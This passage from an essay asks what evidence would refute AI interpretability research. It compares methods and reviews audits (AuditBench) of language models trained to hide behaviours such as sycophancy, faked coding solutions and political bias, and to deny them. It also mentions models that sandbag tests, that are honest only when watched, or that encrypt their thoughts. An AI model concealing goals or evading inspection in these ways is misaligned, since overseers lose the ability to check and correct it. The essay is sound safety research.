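To judge how far this applies to interpretability, it helps to list what each method assumes.

| Method | Linearity | Sparsity | Human-understandable parts | Labels | Trustworthy describer |
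|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Parameter decomposition | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Weight-sparse models | No | Imposed by training | Yes | No | No |
| Linear probes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Steering vectors | Yes | No | No | A few | No |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Activation oracles | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
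| Natural language autoencoders | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

"Partly" covers several situations. SAEs and parameter decomposition find their parts without a describer, but researchers rely on a language model to label most of them. Natural language autoencoders need no labels for most of their training, but that training starts from summaries that another model wrote.

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders share a row because they make the same assumptions, so if all three fail, that should count as little more than one failure. Parameter decomposition is harder to place, because it shares their reliance on sparsity but works on weights instead of activations.

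One method's success can also support an assumption it shares with a method that failed. Linear probes and steering vectors rely on linearity as much as SAEs do, and they have worked in Gemini and in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. So at least some important concepts correspond roughly to directions, and the problems with SAEs probably have another cause, perhaps sparsity or the training objective.

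Natural language autoencoders and SAEs both learn by minimising reconstruction error, but the table has no column for this, so the two methods look almost independent in it. They do differ in some ways, since the best-known fault of natural language autoencoders, inventing details, is one that SAEs don't have. The table also leaves out other things that could make methods fail together, such as testing them all on the same few models.

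The eight rows therefore amount to perhaps three or four separate bets, and only the top row has a long record of losing to simpler methods. The evidence so far is closer to one failure than to five, which would leave the programme at about 51% on the illustrative numbers.

Enumerative safety has fewer independent chances left than the narrower goal of catching some kinds of deception, because probes and steering vectors can't supply the complete list that enumerative safety needs. The main candidates are the methods in the top three rows, which all need sparsity and understandable parts.

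A flaw shared by every method in the table protects the programme from refutation only if some other method could avoid it, as physical separation did for Prout. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that, in the worst case, an AI may encrypt its thoughts. If that defeated every method in the table and every other method anyone could invent as well, the programme would not be viable, at least for such a system.

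### New methods, new goals and wider definitions

Supporters can also protect interpretability by changing the claim rather than the methods, and this is harder to notice.

Researchers can avoid refutation by changing the goal. Partial understanding is easier to reach than complete understanding, so they are at least as likely to reach it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that researchers will reach complete understanding, and repeated failures lower this to 20%. If they switch to talking about useful partial understanding, they can keep reporting 60%, which hides the drop. There is nothing wrong with adopting the easier goal, and Google DeepMind's team did so openly. But success at it doesn't cancel the evidence that complete understanding is less likely.

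A goal can also change without anyone announcing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. An explanation that fails at one level may pass at a looser one. Unless researchers set the level beforehand, they can always find one at which they succeeded.

Supporters can also widen the definition. If "interpretability" covers any useful work on how models behave, its success is guaranteed. DeepMind's black-box work on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script, for instance, should not count as a success for looking inside models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability would exclude it, because they require explanations to concern the network itself and to trace causes step by step. Their definition also excludes a linear probe that only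 detects a correlation. They further require explanations to be falsifiable, which means yielding testable predictions, as a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains.

Widening a definition can be justified if it leads to new predictions. The chemists who rescued Prout's idea had to stretch the concept of a pure element to call chlorine a mixture, since no chemical reaction could split it. But this led them to predict that physical methods would separate it. Lakatos contrasts this with the followers of Descartes, who reinterpreted Newton's gravity as the effect of pushes between bodies and predicted nothing new. He called that a merely linguistic exercise. By the same test, moving from activations to weights was a real change because it led to new experiments, whereas renaming a linear probe "interpretability" would not lead to any.

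The comments under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* show how a goal can shrink in the course of an argument. One commenter asked whether a weakened ambitious aim is just pragmatic work. They began with the strongest version of the aim, in which some person can answer any question about the AI without handing the question to another system, and ended with one that requires only answers more robust than pragmatic ones. The commenter still likes most of the research and wants it in the field's portfolio, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future AI systems, but dislikes the appeal to "<probably impossible thing>" as a reason for doing it.

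The other commenter replies that deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade, which is a good reply because it can be tested. Researchers could build one detector from a thorough explanation and another by the simplest method that works, optimise a model against each to the same extent, and see which fails first. If the detector built from the thorough explanation lasts no longer, the weakened ambitious aim loses much of what distinguishes it. Until someone runs such a test, the two camps differ mainly in what they hope for and how long they are willing to wait. The same commenter thinks "promising" should mean that research could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps helped by a great deal of AI labour. This definition includes a time frame, but "could lead somewhere" is too vague to be refuted.

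A mathematician in the discussion suggests that there might be good explanations for many small regions of a model's inputs, together covering everything that matters, but no single explanation for all the inputs. Neither side has accounted for this possibility. Ambitious researchers could call it a success or a failure, and they would be more believable if they decided now which it would be.

### Why a portfolio can still be reasonable

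None of this makes it wrong to try many methods. Doctors don't conclude a disease is untreatable because one drug has failed, and it makes sense for different companies to test different drugs. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* welcomes the complementary approaches of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and hopes researchers will diversify.

With the earlier numbers, the chance that a single method succeeds is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The chance that at least one of five independent methods succeeds is about 50%, but if all five succeed or fail together, it is still 18%. Independence makes a portfolio more likely to succeed, and it also makes the portfolio's failure more informative. Supporters who ask for money because they have five separate chances can't later count five failures as one, unless they have since learned that the methods shared a flaw. For example, many of the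 drugs that failed against Alzheimer's disease targeted the same protein, so their failures were weaker evidence about other approaches than their number suggests.

Medical researchers can refute the claim that a particular drug helps patients by a stated amount within a stated time, but not the claim that some cure exists. Interpretability researchers could make their claims refutable by setting similar limits. For example, they might claim that by the end of 2028, auditors with access to a model's internals and a budget of $1 million will find the planted goal in at least 40 of 50 test models. This is still a claim that some method exists, but it would be refuted if auditors missed that target within the deadline and budget.

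In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that the "concrete tasks" people call for will leave it unclear what worked unless researchers specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information people receive and the scoring rule. In her example, an auditor uses SAE explanations to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. If the auditor does badly, the explanations may be useless, but the task may also have been too hard, or the auditor may have assumed a different scoring rule.

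She therefore recommends calculating two benchmarks in advance: the best score anyone could get from knowing only how common toxic training is, and the score an ideal reasoner would get from all the information provided. Suppose half the models had toxic training, so that guessing gives 50%. If the ideal reasoner would score 55%, even a perfect explanation could add only 5 points, and we would learn almost nothing from a failure. If the ideal reasoner would score 95%, a method with which auditors score only 52% has clearly failed. DeepMind's test on harmful requests had a related problem, because the linear probe's score was near-perfect and SAEs could hardly beat it.

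Some researchers already set thresholds for themselves. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, fixed numerical thresholds before the analysis. It argues that a claim that misses its threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". It credits this practice with three of its most useful results, including a negative answer to a conjecture the project had been testing, because the thresholds made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". This practice is still unusual. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that mechanistic research states refutable hypotheses better than some other interpretability research does, but judges that many current interpretations still fall short.

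Missing a deadline wouldn't refute the unrestricted claim, and supporters could always set a new deadline. But they would have to announce it publicly, so funders could compare the new promise with the old one and see whether the task had become easier or the budget had grown.

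## Results that would count against interpretability as a whole

No result can refute the claim that some method will eventually work. But developers have to decide well before then how far to rely on interpretability, and funders have to decide how much to spend on it. Four kinds of result could reasonably change those decisions for the whole field and not just for one method:

- An assumption that every method needs is false.
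- Methods with little in common all fail on models small enough to understand.
- Auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs beat auditors who also see its internals, on tasks where the internals should matter most.
- The methods work, but they can't show that a model is aligned.

### Many explanations for one network

Interpretability methods seem to share few assumptions. Linear probes, for example, don't need features to be sparse, and natural language autoencoders don't need them to be directions. But every method needs evidence from a model's internals to favour correct accounts of the model over incorrect ones. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine its value, given the assumptions of their statistical model. Some researchers now ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

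*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two different circuits pass the same test. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and its output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests whether a circuit is responsible for the output by setting the nodes outside it to 0. Keeping only A gives the right output every time, and so does keeping only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because each has one node.

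Changing single nodes in the full network distinguishes between the explanations. When X is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because B is still on. If only A mattered, the output would be 0. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only B matters, so the network must use both. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that damaging one part at a time misses parallel pathways like these, while restoring one part at a time in a damaged network finds them.

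In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking for "first without second" and "second without first" and accepting either. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total.

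The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These numbers partly reflect a permissive test. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers after the researchers cut away everything else, so they never had to show that the missing parts didn't matter. In the example with A and B, that step decided between the explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria under which researchers must justify leaving a part out, though they found that simplicity alone couldn't single out one explanation. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, which gives some hope for language models.

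They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that another works equally well.

For checking alignment, this reply works only if the rival explanations agree about what is dangerous. Suppose that according to one explanation a model is always honest, and according to another it is honest only when it thinks someone can check. Both might fit every test so far. A test on an input where they disagree would settle the matter, but someone has to find such an input first.

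More recent work suggests that language models also have this problem, but to widely varying degrees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative explanations were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and found that the evidence for a circuit did not hold up across them. The circuits also differed in function, not just in how they were described.

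The evidence would count against interpretability as a whole if explanations that contradict each other about dangerous behaviour kept passing the strictest tests anyone could run, including tests that change the parts of the model each explanation leaves out. Nobody has shown that this happens. Such a result would mostly damage ambitious interpretability, which depends on identifying the algorithm a model actually uses. It would matter less for a probe that detects cyberattacks in new data, because that probe has already passed the test its users care about.

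### A translator that can fit anything

Many researchers test explanations by *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. For example, an algorithm for completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" could record whether the giver was named first or second, then answer with the other name. Changing the recorded value from "second" to "first" makes the algorithm answer "John" instead of "Mary". The explanation passes the test if the network also answers "John" when the matching part is given the value it has in a sentence where the giver was named first.

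The network may spread the variable over many neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* that translates activations into a form where the variable has its own place, and translates them back after the swap. The map is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be anything. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, provided that:

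- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text
- no layer loses any information about the input
- every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

If every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the map, not the network. The algorithm scored 100% even when Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task with the names at all.

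*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the result to earlier arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that naive definitions make it trivial for a physical system to count as carrying out a computation. It also points out that the new result requires a completely unconstrained map.

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed. Linear maps also gave more sensible results than nonlinear ones. They came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But linear maps can still mislead. They sometimes scored higher than the model did, and *Parasite Features* (2026) found that they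 can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers were looking for.

Causal abstraction needs controls: a limit on the map, set beforehand; test inputs that differ from the training inputs; and the same analysis on a random network. If explanations of trained models did no better than explanations of random ones under these controls, that would count seriously against any attempt to explain a model, though not against using a probe purely as a detector. Existing results don't show this.

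They are more worrying for some of the newer methods than for SAEs. An activation oracle or a verbaliser is a very powerful nonlinear translator. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these methods, but they can fail in a similar way, by computing themselves an answer that the model under study never computed.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

If people can understand a large network completely, they should be able to understand a tiny one completely too. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

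ARC uses an unusually exact standard for explanations. An explanation should let someone estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples, at least as well as they could by testing it on random examples with the same compute. This standard is hard to meet because random testing is already precise. If a model is right about 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random examples typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

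To claim full understanding, ARC also adds up how surprising the explanation is, in bits. The total includes each fact about the weights that someone has to check and that could have turned out otherwise, plus anything left unexplained. It should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. For the network with 10 parameters, the total is about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, and 22 come from two pairs of numbers that happen to agree to about 1 part in 2,000.

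| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC has explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Everything, including an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, with an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons, with no adequate estimate of the accuracy |

ARC did make progress on the network with 432 parameters. One neuron tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others track the largest number with one recent entry left out. These values are useful because, in a list such as 3, 9, 5, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, which is the second-largest number, while leaving out any other entry gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But that network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the 16 to anything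 in its own design. ARC worked out five of them, and most of the others have too many connections for the same approach.

Readers who commented on *AlgZoo* took the analysis further. One fitted a simple formula to four of the neurons with an explained variance of 0.992, but hadn't yet looked at 10 of the others. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the model, and divided the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". When someone asked for an estimate of the model's accuracy derived from the weights, the second reader produced a more detailed analysis but wasn't sure it was what ARC wanted.

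It is sobering that a network of 16 neurons has been so hard to understand. But few people have worked on it, and they have mostly used the same approach of studying weights and activations by hand, so their failures are not independent. ARC's standard is also much stricter than the ones researchers use to judge other methods. And a small network isn't necessarily easy to understand, since it may have to use each neuron for several jobs. Gao's team found that their wider sparse models were easier to interpret.

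A fair test would give several teams the same budget to study new networks of this kind, with the standard for success fixed beforehand. One team might use sparse dictionary learning, another parameter decomposition, and another the more automatic estimates that ARC hopes to develop. If they all failed after a serious effort, that would be strong evidence against ambitious interpretability. Language models can easily do these tasks, and ARC calls a full understanding of its tiny models practically a prerequisite for a full understanding of language models. The failure would matter much less to people who use probes or steering vectors, which don't require fully understanding a network.

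### Audits of models with something to hide

Access to a model's internals should help most when the model hides something. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Google DeepMind regards this kind of exercise as a real test of whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model, and credits SAEs with helping. We can't tell how much they helped from the number of successful teams, since searching the training data also worked. Human teams are also hard to find, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

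Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

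| Extra tool | Needs internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside a chat | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. Tools that use internals helped on the models easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the black-box tools did better even there. SAEs made little difference on any type of model. Their best case was a model made sceptical of AI regulation by training on invented documents. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with SAEs, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with two of the black-box tools.

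Some of this gap reflects how well the agent could use its tools. The three successful tools in the table used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, they were no better than ordinary chat. On a model that faked solutions to coding problems, the SAEs picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A better auditor might have got more out of the SAEs.

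The models may also have been too easy for black-box methods. They had learned not to reveal their hidden behaviours when replying as an assistant, but the most successful tools put them in a different role. That might not work on a model that hid a goal without being trained to. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are also obvious in ordinary conversation, so there is no reason to expect access to internals to help. On the other hand, narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, which should have favoured tools that examine them.

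On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So black-box methods didn't really win there, because no method worked well.

Other audits favor interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Descriptions of activations also helped in Anthropic's audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. But AuditBench is the broadest comparison so far, and I think it is the most troubling of the four kinds of evidence because it concerns a task that interpretability is supposed to be good at.

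A fair test would give both sides the same compute and put the same effort into making their tools usable. It would also use models whose secrets are protected against good black-box attacks as well as direct questions. If auditors without access to internals still won, pragmatic interpretability would suffer most, because its supporters want it judged by results. Like any win by a black-box baseline, the result would also weaken the case for access to internals. Supporters of the ambitious aim could reply that nobody has yet had a full understanding of a model to use in an audit.

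### Finding a hidden goal and showing that there is none

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the agent never has to decide whether a model is clean. Someone checking a new model before release does. This is much harder than showing that a model has a hidden goal, which takes only one discovery, because ruling out a hidden goal would take an exhaustive search.

Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden goals, as the best tool in AuditBench does, then finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, as on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Repeating the audit won't help much if it misses the same goals every time.

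Even a perfect record in tests would leave some doubt. To be 95% confident that an audit misses fewer than 1% of hidden goals, researchers would have to try it on about 300 models with planted goals and find every goal. That confidence would apply only to goals that resemble the planted ones. A goal that arises by accident in training could be more diffuse, and it might have survived because the developers' methods didn't detect it.

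Explaining the model's good behaviour doesn't close this gap either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers may find one real cause of a behaviour without finding the others. Most methods for finding circuits also explain a single token, whereas a hidden goal could shape choices over a long task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that guarantees may require much more precise explanations than monitoring or steering do. They add that mechanistic interpretability explains a model, but what acts in the world is a system, which may combine the model with tools or other models. A complete account of the model might still leave out behaviour that emerges only from the combination.

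Rare behaviour is a particular problem because a developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10 million. Estimates derived from the weights don't have this limit, which is partly why ARC is interested in them. But ARC is still trying to match random sampling on a network with 432 parameters, and certifying a large model would require beating sampling on events too rare to sample.

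A fair test of certification would give auditors a mix of models with and without planted goals and ask them to identify the clean ones, with a maximum error rate fixed in advance. A separate team should design some of the goals to evade the auditors' methods. The clean models would need care, because ordinary models have unplanned quirks, as Sheshadri and colleagues found with Llama.

Auditors might well do badly on such a test while still finding many of the planted goals. That result would count strongly against enumerative safety, and against using interpretability to verify that a model is aligned. Interpretability would still be useful, because developers can act on each problem it finds, such as the misaligned behaviour that steering exposed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The failure also wouldn't justify going back to relying on behavioural tests alone, since that model had passed them.
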